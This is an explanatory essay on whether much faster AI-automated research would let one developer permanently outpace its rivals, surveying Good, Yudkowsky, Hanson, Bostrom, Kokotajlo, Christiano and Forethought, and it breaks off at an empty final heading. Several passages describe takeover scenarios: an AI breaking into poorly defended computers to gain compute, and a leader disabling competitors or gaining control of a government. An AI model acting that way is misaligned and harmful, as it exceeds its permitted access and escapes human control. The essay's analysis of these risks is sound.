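# Would much faster AI research let one developer pull away from the rest?

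## How research speed, lags and capability gaps are measured

AI companies now use their own AI systems for part of the research that produces better systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, describes these systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation of AI research is on the way. If it comes, the research could run many times faster than human staff can run it. The first developer to automate its research might then leave its rivals far behind, or the rivals might automate theirs soon afterwards and keep up.

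Suppose two developers' best systems are three months apart. The leader hands its research over to AI and starts working 20 times as fast as its human staff did. Three months later, the follower has a system as good as the leader's was at the handover, and it does the same. The follower is still three months behind, but the difference in what the two companies' systems can do has become much larger. "Gap" can mean either the delay or the difference in capability, so each needs its own name. "Faster research" also has two meanings that need separate names.

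### What goes into AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas, such as a technique that might improve performance or a guess about why a model behaves oddly, and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and putting together datasets. They run the experiments, spreading large ones over many machines and watching for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

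Most experiments are small training runs, in which a model learns from data. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) sketch a typical month at a leading company. One big training run uses most of the computing power. Several teams share the rest, each doing about one small run a week, with even smaller runs in between to test and debug the code. Ideas that work at the smallest size get a larger test, and those that still work are used in the big run.

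The inputs to AI research are people (or AI doing their work), computing power and data. Forethought, a research nonprofit, models progress in AI software using only cognitive labour and experimental compute, which is the computing power used to test new algorithms. Experimental compute doesn't include the power a company uses to train its finished models or run them for customers. Labour and experimental compute limit each other. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that researchers need chips to learn which of their ideas work, and that without researchers the chips would have nothing useful to run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes data among the possible bottlenecks, but companies generate some of their training data with AI, so data is partly a product of the other two inputs.

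A developer can get a more capable model by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. If reaching the same test score takes half as much computing power this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. Most of the argument about very fast research concerns algorithmic efficiency, because a developer can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas better chips take a long time to manufacture in quantity.

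AI can take over some or all of this work, and so far it has done so unevenly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Claude could also match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it remained much weaker at choosing goals. The increase in code also made human code review a bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project as a whole becomes just under twice as fast.

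### Labour speedup and progress speedup

The labour speedup is how many times more research work gets done per day when AI does it than when human staff work alone. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a speedup of four as one where the company would be just as happy to give up its AI systems if all its technical staff could work four hours for every one, without tiring. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), a set of interviews with five researchers at leading companies, asked them to imagine a far more extreme case, with 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times as much labour.

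Those two factors of 30 are not quite interchangeable. Extra copies help with work that can be done in parallel. When each experiment depends on the previous result, only extra speed helps, and it shortens only the thinking and coding between experiments. The interviewees expected that even with all this labour, limited computing power for experiments would hold back progress.

That is why the progress speedup, which is how many times faster AI methods improve, is usually the smaller number. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing the same company with and without the help of AI, with no large increase in computing power either way. If five weeks of research without AI would achieve as much as one week with it, the progress speedup is five. They also guess a progress speedup of five for an AI that makes coding about 100 times faster but leaves people to choose the experiments. That is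 higher than Amdahl's law gives in the example above, partly because a company that could code that quickly would choose different projects.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, converts one speedup into the other with a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

progress speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If computing power is held fixed, the second factor is 1. A labour speedup of 2.83, which Kwa infers from the growth in Anthropic's code output, then gives a progress speedup of 1.77. Doubling the pace of progress takes a labour speedup of about 3.5. Tripling computing power with no help from AI gives a progress speedup of about 1.6. Nobody has tested the formula at the extremes, but it gives a rough sense of scale. A progress speedup of 20 would take a labour speedup of roughly 230, and the 900-fold increase in labour from the interviews would give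 a progress speedup of about 42.

Some estimates extend to AI progress as a whole, including the contribution of more and better hardware. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* works through a case with a labour speedup of three. It assumes that limited computing power takes away a quarter of the extra speed, so software improves 2.5 times as fast as before. It also assumes that software accounts for two fifths of all AI progress and that the other three fifths continue at the old pace. Overall progress is then 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 times as fast as before, so the same company can be described as three times faster or 1.6 times faster, depending on whether the figure refers to labour or overall progress.

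Reported speedups use two different baselines. A progress speedup compares research with AI to the same research without it, while other figures compare one year with the next. The two can differ because a company may use AI just to keep up its present pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that this will take more and more automation if good ideas are getting harder to find. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is a comparison between years. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported it for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

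### Lag and progress gap

The lag is the calendar time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The progress gap is the distance between them in years of progress at the human-led pace, the pace before AI took over the research. At that pace the two measures are equal, so a follower with a three-month lag is 0.25 years of progress behind.

If the leader's methods instead improve at 20 times that pace, the leader makes 0.25 × 20 = 5 years of progress in three months. The follower spends those three months reaching the leader's starting point, then speeds up to the same pace. From then on, it is 5 years of progress behind, which takes three months to cover at 20 years of progress per year. The lag is therefore unchanged, even though the progress gap has grown twentyfold.

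In the other case only the leader speeds up, perhaps because the follower lacks the chips, or because the leader keeps its best research system to itself and the follower cannot build an equivalent. The follower continues at the human-led pace, so the lag grows as well.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress since then | Gap and lag if the follower speeds up at month 3 | Gap and lag if the follower never speeds up |
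|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 years | 0.25 years; 3 months | 0.25 years; 3 months |
| 3 | 5 years | 5 years; 3 months | 5 years; 5 years |
| 6 | 10 years | 5 years; 3 months | 9.75 years; 9.75 years |
| 12 | 20 years | 5 years; 3 months | 19.25 years; 19.25 years |

Real cases would probably fall in between. When both developers move at steady speeds, the lag grows each year by the leader's speed divided by the follower's speed, minus one. If the leader runs at 20 times the human-led pace and the follower at 10 times, the follower falls another calendar year behind each year. The same happens if the leader runs at only twice the human-led pace and the follower at the human-led pace itself. Because the lag's growth depends on the ratio of the two speeds, a modest speedup that only one developer has can widen the lag more than an enormous one that both have.

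These lags measure how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level, so nobody can observe them directly. The measured lags between real developers compare the date when the leader reached some level with the date when the follower matched it. The two kinds of lag are equal while both developers move at the same steady speed, but they differ greatly in the last row of the table. After a year at the human-led pace, the follower there has only just matched what the leader had about two weeks after speeding up. An observer would record a lag of eleven and a half months, when the follower is more than 19 years from the leader's current level. A short measured lag is good evidence about the past, but anyone relying on it would be slow to notice that a leader had broken away.

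The 5 years in the example are years of improvement in methods, which are only part of AI progress. If software accounts for two fifths of AI progress, as in the estimate above, then methods that improve 20 times faster make AI progress as a whole 8.6 times faster. A three-month lag would then equal a little over two years of overall progress.

So far both speeds have been constant, but research might keep getting faster as better AI does better research. This is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but METR notes that people use the term in conflicting ways: for any feedback from AI to AI research, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research with no humans in it. A clearer term is "self-sustaining acceleration", which means AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human staff or computing power. Whether it would happen depends largely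 on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

The leader's acceleration does not by itself determine whether the follower falls further behind. Suppose the leader's speed rises from 20 to 40 times the human-led pace, and the follower's speed rises by the same amount three months later. The progress gap ends up at 10 years, but the lag is still three months. In the right-hand column of the table, by contrast, the lag grows without limit although the leader's speed never changes after the first day. Divergence is self-reinforcing growth in the distance between the two, and it requires that being ahead keeps making the leader faster than the follower. Convergence is a shrinking of that distance, for instance because copying a known method is quicker than inventing it.

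### Where the views part

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. The leading developers also have stronger models they have not released, so comparing public products can understate their lead.

Some think the first developer to automate its research would pull away for good, because each improvement would help it make the next one sooner and its rivals would never get the chance to do the same. Others expect rivals to stay close behind. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says knowledge could leak from a leading company when researchers gossip or change jobs, or when outsiders reconstruct its methods from public information. Competitors may also put a lot of effort into something once they learn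 it is possible. A more sceptical view is that research would not speed up very much, because experiments would still need chips and time.

Experts have not settled even how much faster AI progress could get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters considered scenarios where AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. In those scenarios, they gave an 18% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace of overall progress, well short of the 20 times in the example. Thought experiments such as *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* try to estimate how much faster a fully automated company could work.

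People disagree about how large the speedup would be and whether it would lead to further speedups. Both questions depend partly on how far a shortage of computing power would hold back a company with almost unlimited research labour. Even people who agree on these points can disagree about how quickly followers could copy the leader, and so about whether the lag would grow. How much even a gap of several years matters depends on what the leader can do with it, in the market or against other states, before the others catch up.

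## The case that the leader would pull away for good

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He had earlier proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and much more economical machine (Good, 1962).

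Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was far too early. His argument also doesn't need a machine that capable, because an AI that beat people only at AI research could start the same process. But Good was comparing machines with people, and machines could surpass people while ten developers remained equally advanced. Later writers added the claim that one developer would pull away from the rest.

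### Feedback that speeds itself up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, defended that claim in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky expected one system's capability to rise over weeks or hours rather than years, leaving it far smarter than anything else.

To explain the speed, Yudkowsky compared two ways of owning a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it receives growing payments, and the investment grows exponentially. Human knowledge has grown roughly like the second investment because knowledge helps people find more knowledge. Human brains, however, have hardly changed in the last ten thousand years. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking would be improving the brain as well, and Yudkowsky thought it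 would be odd if progress then stayed on the same exponential curve.

Self-improvement might also stop almost at once. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can optimise itself and become perhaps 50% faster, but doing it again brings no further gain. Yudkowsky compared the two outcomes to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one more and grows if it leads to slightly more than one. He thought AI would probably either fizzle or explode, because a smooth, moderate rise would need returns to diminish at just the right rate.

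Yudkowsky's evidence that returns wouldn't diminish too quickly came from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and natural selection seems to have reached them without slowing down. This is weak evidence about engineering, as he partly acknowledged, and he declined to use equations to predict the course of an explosion. Fizzling and exploding are also not the only possibilities for companies where AI takes over research one task at a time. The feedback there can strengthen over several years, and rivals may be going through the same change.

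### Two developers on the same curve

A simple formula shows why feedback of this kind could matter so much for a race. Let A be a developer's level of capability and let *t* be the time in months:

A(t) = 1 / (T − t)

T is the month in which the formula reaches infinity. The curve is the solution of dA/dt = A², so the percentage growth rate is proportional to capability, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. A leader with T = 12 doubles its capability in six months, then in three, then in one and a half.

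A follower with T = 15 has the abilities the leader had three months earlier and improves in exactly the same way.

| Month | Leader's level (start = 1) | Follower's level | Leader divided by follower | The same ratio under steady exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 11.9 | 120 | 3.9 | 31 | 1.25 |

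The last column is different because steady exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. If capability doubles every six months, a developer three months ahead is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, a developer with the same lead is always 8 times as capable. Moving to a faster steady rate widens the gap only once, as in the earlier example of two developers speeding up three months apart. If both developers follow the same path, the ratio keeps growing only while the growth rate keeps rising.

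If human researchers would have needed a year for each doubling, the progress gap in the table grows from about four months to about five years, while the lag stays at three months. The formula has to fail at some point, because nothing real becomes infinite. Suppose both developers hit a ceiling at 100 times the leader's starting level. The leader reaches it after about 11.9 months, when it is 26 times as capable as the follower. The follower reaches it three months later, which closes the gap.

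So even this very favourable formula gives the leader only a few months of great superiority. To pull away for good, it has to stop the follower during those months, or the follower has to be unable to go through the same process. The whole argument then depends on four premises:

- The leader enters the fast phase first, far enough ahead for the head start to matter.
- It keeps its methods and models to itself.
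- It doesn't run into limits before the gap has become large.
- It can use its lead before the others arrive.

Good relied most on the assumption that there was plenty of room for improvement, because he did not consider rival developers. Writers who did consider rivals relied more on other assumptions.

### Why improvements might stay in one place

Yudkowsky's most important premise was that improvements would stay with the AI that made them. This was Hanson's main disagreement with him. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across a whole economy.

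AI programs in 2008 had little in common. Someone writing a new chess program could get a database of past games, but couldn't add what another program had learned. Even two copies of the same program, shown the same apple separately, would store what they learned in forms that the other couldn't read. Yudkowsky thought that improvements to an AI's own code would be about as hard to transfer between differently built systems. An AI able to understand and adapt another system's improvement would already be capable of AI research, and by then he expected an intelligence explosion to have started somewhere. The gains would therefore compound inside one system and never be shared.

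Yudkowsky acknowledged that this could change if the field itself changed drastically, and it has. Leading developers now train large neural networks in broadly similar ways, so a company that learns of a rival's better training method can probably use it. If an improvement stays with one developer today, that is more likely because the developer keeps it secret or the others lack the chips to use it than because their designs are incompatible.

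He also described how a stalled AI might speed up by renting a much larger cluster or breaking into poorly defended computers across the internet. Ten thousand times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself, but that could be enough to start an intelligence explosion. His example was an AI running on a thousand processors. The leading developers already use enormous clusters, so it is much harder to imagine them suddenly getting ten thousand times as much computing power.

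### Whether the head start is long enough

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether the leader pulls away depends on how long the move from human-level to vastly superhuman AI takes, compared with the usual time gap between rival projects. If the move took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began, but if it took decades, several projects would go through it together.

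Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites and intercontinental missiles, to gauge the usual gap between the leader and the runner-up. The runner-up was behind by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. Spies often helped the side that was behind, but these were big state projects that needed rockets and reactors, and software might spread faster.

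Between the two extremes, a project could win even though its rival had already started. In Bostrom's example, the move takes a year and one project has a six-month lead. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. The project then reaches the "crossover", after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and the rest takes only three months. The leader finishes in month 12. Its rival, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15.

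The result is sensitive to the size of the lead. With a three-month lead, the rival would reach the crossover just as the leader finished, and with a one-month lead, the rival would have passed the crossover two months before then. Bostrom's argument therefore depends most on the head start. Today's best open models lag by some months, and a lag in that range could produce either outcome in his example.

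Bostrom also gave a reason why the lag itself might grow. Followers normally benefit from the leader's work, but a developer that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's latest methods, because they depend on earlier advances that it doesn't have. An AI workforce might also leak fewer secrets than a human one, since it would have no unhappy employees for a competitor to hire.

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. He thought a project that had one could disable its competitors and make its position permanent. In the two-developer example, doing so would keep the follower from catching up at the ceiling.

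Shulman (2011) considered a state that begins an intelligence explosion a few months before its rivals, which could leave them many generations of technology behind. Shulman thought a gap that large was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than a lead of one generation. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares this kind of advantage to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. A state with such an advantage has a strong incentive to use it before it disappears. But the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it had its monopoly, so a leader that could shut out a rival won't necessarily do so.

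### Could a gradual takeoff produce the same result?

Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to leave several projects close together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *Takeoff Forecast*, argued in 2019 that one project could still pull far ahead. For the sake of argument, he accepted a more gradual takeoff, associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast.

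Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered them. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years' worth of it would take between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leader also wouldn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use every public idea and its own secret ones, while its rivals couldn't use its secrets.

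The argument therefore depends mainly on secrecy. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than spying and leaks, which would still depend largely on people and their institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. Britain, however, failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country. Kokotajlo's explanation was that a whole economy is much harder to seal off than one AI project.

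He later found a serious mistake in his own argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose rivals gain 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that they lack, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone becomes ten times as fast, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

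Whether the leader would pull away depends on where its new ideas come from. If every developer keeps everything secret, a three-year lead remains a three-year lead when research speeds up. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, which stay the same number of seconds apart. If instead 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which its rivals can also use, its lead measured in time shrinks dramatically.

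With this correction, a speedup shared by everyone doesn't by itself bring the leader any closer to a decisive advantage. In the example, 30 years of progress at the old pace is 3,000 ideas, so a leader that starts with 300 secret ideas has to increase its stock tenfold. Kokotajlo concluded that a takeoff spread across many developers makes a decisive lead less likely, almost the opposite of what he had argued before. He still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. Christiano found such a lead plausible for a major nation, but not for a company.

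Current AI development is probably closer to the secretive case than a whole industrial economy was, because a few companies do a large share of the most advanced work and hold back their strongest models. But secrecy alone only preserves the lag. For the lag to grow, something else would have to happen, such as a follower running short of chips or losing the shelter Bostrom describes.

### Software alone, or the whole chip industry

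The answer also depends on which part of AI development feeds back on itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips and chipmaking equipment, and AI and robots build more chip factories and produce more chips. If the software loop is strong enough on its own, it produces a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. If it isn't, progress might still accelerate once the other loops are running.

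| What has to improve for progress to keep accelerating | Longest delay at today's speeds | Who would have power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | About three months to train a new model | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the US |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to bring new technology into factories and produce the chips | The same owners, with influence for chip-industry countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
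| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build new factories | Many countries and industries, quite possibly including China and the Gulf states |

A leader is most likely to pull away for good in a software explosion, because it wouldn't have to wait for a supplier to build anything and could use each improvement in its own research soon after finding it. Most of the computing power used for AI and most of the leading developers are in the United States, so Forethought thinks a large enough explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company. If chips also have to improve, the leader needs factories and machines that others own. Those suppliers can bargain with it, sell to its rivals or refuse to cooperate, and the longer delays give followers more time to catch up.

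This case depends most on the size of the explosion. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could improve a trillionfold, or about 40 doublings, before reaching physical limits. It considers one doubling a day as a theoretical upper limit on speed. At that rate, the leader would use up all the available improvements in under six weeks, before a rival three months behind had begun.

Training times make this extreme case hard to reach. As long as a new model takes three months to train, a rival three months behind trails by only about one model generation. Some improvements don't need a new model and take only days to test, but Forethought expects these to run into diminishing returns eventually. Better software could also shorten training to less than three months.

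In another of Forethought's scenarios, the software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold improvement, and further acceleration has to wait for better chips or more factories. A follower three months behind might then reach the same level before the leader got much further. The leader's early software advantage would matter less, and the next stage would depend much more on who could build and supply the hardware.

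## The case that rivals would stay close behind

AI research could become extremely fast without leaving one developer far ahead. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) argues that one project could pull ahead, but it begins by summarising the opposite view. On that view, many projects would advance together as progress spread between them through trade and theft. The leader would always have some rivals that were only slightly less powerful, and they could form coalitions against it.

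### Many small advances

Robin Hanson doubts that a single developer could take over, mainly because it would have a small share of the world's researchers and money but would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. Better software helps people write better software, but if it helps the leader's rivals nearly as much, everyone speeds up and the leader gains little.

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to build tools that help improve one another, keeping the best ones secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But the team didn't become radically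 more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart's tools left the thinking to people, so his case is weak evidence about AI that can do the research itself. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed largely because the team's output didn't do enough to increase the team's ability to improve.

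Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger if resources are unequal, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be smaller if firms need inputs from one another, if information leaks, or if shared standards make the leaks easier to use. AI developers today use similar designs, which makes leaks more useful, but they have very unequal supplies of chips.

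*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a longer list of fifteen reasons from Hanson. They include that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, that better hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Hanson saw intelligence as skill at many separate mental tasks, so he thought there was no single place to improve it. A small team might build a better Go program in secret, but an AI that could do most of the mental work in an economy would need far more improvements, and Hanson expected many firms to contribute them.

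Hanson suggested a way to test whether AI progress comes in unusually large jumps. If it does, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields, and he expected the same of machine learning. But he acknowledged that citations might reflect how a paper ranks within its field rather than how large an advance it makes, in which case the test would show very little.

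Yudkowsky thinks events have gone against Hanson. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed AlphaGo, which plays Go; AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and GPT-3, a single language model that could do many tasks. Hanson's picture of intelligence as a large collection of separately built parts looks less plausible now that one company can train a model with such a wide range of abilities. But several companies have trained such models, so Hanson may still be right that no single project would get far ahead.

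### A weaker version comes first

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so it tends to come first. This reasoning applies to AI even if AI doesn't have many separate parts. Before any AI is excellent at improving AI, another will be mediocre at it and will already be changing the world. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although it would be much faster than any past economic growth.

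Competition would keep the projects close together. Suppose someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. The weaker system could also give its owner a large military advantage. The builder of the stronger system would then face rivals that were already rich and powerful.

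Yudkowsky objected that a small technical difference can have very large effects. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make each AI system as useful as they can. He also thought big jumps were easier in areas with little investment, such as Go, than they would be in an industry that had invested trillions of dollars.

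Coding assistants have developed much as Christiano predicted. In 2021 he considered OpenAI's new coding model, Codex, useless, but he expected a series of gradually better assistants to make coding much faster well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. AI now writes most of the code at some leading companies, and several developers offer competing assistants. His economic prediction looks less secure, because world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If AI research took off in the next year or two, that would probably count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

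Gradual progress also doesn't guarantee that developers stay close. The two developers on the accelerating curve in the previous section both improved smoothly, and one still became 31 times as capable as the other. The slightly worse AI that comes first might be the leader's own previous model. Christiano's argument works best if rivals can spend similar amounts on similar projects at about the same time.

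### Growth through trade

A developer that keeps its innovations to itself gives up the money it could make by selling them. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists this as one factor that could shorten a lead, since rivals that do sell might outcompete the developer. Christiano argued that companies let others use their technology because the payments fund further research, so a company that refused would fall behind.

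Trade may also limit how much faster a large company or country can grow than everyone else. Suppose the world economy has a size of 100 and trade between one country and the rest adds 2 a year to each side. A country of size 1 triples in a year, while the rest of the world grows by about 2%. A country of size 50 grows by 4%, the same as the rest. Some real cases fit this pattern. Tesla's revenue grew by an average of 50% a year for a decade while it had a small share of the car market, and the fast-growing "Asian Tiger" economies slowed down as they caught up with richer countries. A country that stops trading escapes this limit, but then it has to make everything itself.

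The example assumes that both sides gain equally from trade. A developer with the only AI able to do certain work could charge a high price and keep most of the gains. It also wouldn't need to reveal how the AI worked, just as Google makes money from its search engine without publishing the algorithms. And it might not need the revenue for a while. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time. Such losses might be harder to sustain in an economy growing extremely fast, because a backer that could afford the research one year might be relatively poor the next.

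Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a case where countries with larger economies grow faster. Without trade, the largest country would eventually produce nearly all of the world's output, provided growth became fast enough for output to double every couple of years. With trade, the largest trading bloc has the advantage. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a larger bloc and outgrow it.

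This example assumes that everyone gets the AI technology at the same time, which a leader would try to prevent. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard. A coalition against it would also have to keep its own discoveries from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult because a large part of the world economy has many more people who might leak or sell secrets than a single company does. The second- to tenth-strongest countries seldom join forces against the strongest, though together they could often defeat it.

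### Starting from the leader's latest model

Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued that AI systems that improve AI could secure America's lead over China. The economist Parker Whitfill doubts this, because a follower might be able to use the leader's AI too.

Suppose a developer uses its sixth model to train its seventh, uses the seventh to train its eighth, and then sells access to the eighth. A follower buys access and uses the eighth model to train a ninth. The follower did not pay to develop the seventh and eighth, so it spends much less than the leader to reach the ninth. Whitfill thinks the follower could even end up ahead.

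For that to happen, the leader would have to be slow to build its own ninth model. If both start on the day the eighth goes on sale, and both take three months, they finish together. The follower also needs enough chips for the experiments and the training. Buying access to a model doesn't reveal how the leader made it, so a follower whose methods are several generations old may first have to use the eighth model to rediscover the leader's improvements. Very fast AI researchers might do this quickly, but it would still take some time and computing power.

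Even if the follower can manage all this, the leader might not sell its best model. Suppose the leader keeps each new model to itself for six months, so the follower starts work on every generation six months later. The follower is then two generations behind if each generation takes three months, and six behind if faster research cuts that to one month, although the lag is still six months. The lag itself can grow if the leader stops releasing its strongest models altogether, or sells only narrow or much weaker ones.

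Leading developers already have stronger models than the ones they sell, which is a serious problem for Whitfill's argument. A leader that keeps a model private loses sales, but if chips are scarce, it may prefer to use its chips for its own research. However, the leader can't stop other developers from selling their models, so if the company in second place is only slightly behind and wants customers, followers can use its latest model instead.

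Selling the model but barring competitors from using it for AI research would probably work less well. The developer could put a ban in its terms and close suspicious accounts, but a competitor could buy access through someone else, and much AI research looks like ordinary programming. OpenAI says the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI hides the full written reasoning of some of its models so that competitors can't train on it. But a competitor that relied on the developer's model for all its research would need to use it heavily for months, which would be harder to hide, and the developer could cut off access at any point.

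A follower that stole the leader's model could get around both restrictions. Like Bostrom, a commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects fewer leaks once AI does all the research, and adds that a developer further into an intelligence explosion would be better at defending its computers. But while people still did some of the work, spies could recruit them, and the leader might lose its model before the period of fastest progress began.

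### When the leader runs out of improvements

Even followers that could copy nothing might catch up once the leader neared the ceiling on what software can do with a given set of chips. The leader would probably slow down as it approached that ceiling, while its followers still had easier improvements to make. The previous section's example assumed instead that the leader kept improving at full speed until it reached the ceiling.

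Suppose algorithmic efficiency can double ten times, for a total improvement of about a thousandfold. Progress speeds up as AI gets better at research, then slows near the limit. The follower goes through the same process three months after the leader.

| Months since AI took over the leader's research | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's efficiency divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
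| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 12 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The leader's advantage peaks at 16 times and disappears nine months later. For most of that time, the follower stays three months behind the leader. The advantage shrinks because the leader makes less progress in three months than it used to. The three-month lag starts to shrink only after month 12, when the leader has nothing left to improve.

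A follower that never speeds up can also reach the limit on software improvement, but much later. If the limit is ten doublings away and each takes the follower a year, it needs ten years. The limit makes the gap in software temporary, but the gap could still last for months or many years, depending on how much room there is for improvement and how fast the follower can move.

The two developers might still be unequal at the end. If both have equally good software but the leader has five times as many chips, the leader can run five times as many copies of the same AI. Better chips would also raise the limit, and a leader that had used its advantage to design them or buy up the supply could start pulling ahead again.

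In the table, the leader is at least eight times as efficient as the follower for only four or five months. That is too short to build a chip factory, but it might be long enough to buy large numbers of existing chips or break into a rival's computers. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* says that leading companies can also lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to compete, and suggests that a company might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, without defeating it in a war. The follower's AI would be three months behind the leader's, which might be close enough to protect its computers or warn a government about the lobbying, but it wouldn't get back any chips the leader had already bought.

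## The case that research would not speed up very much

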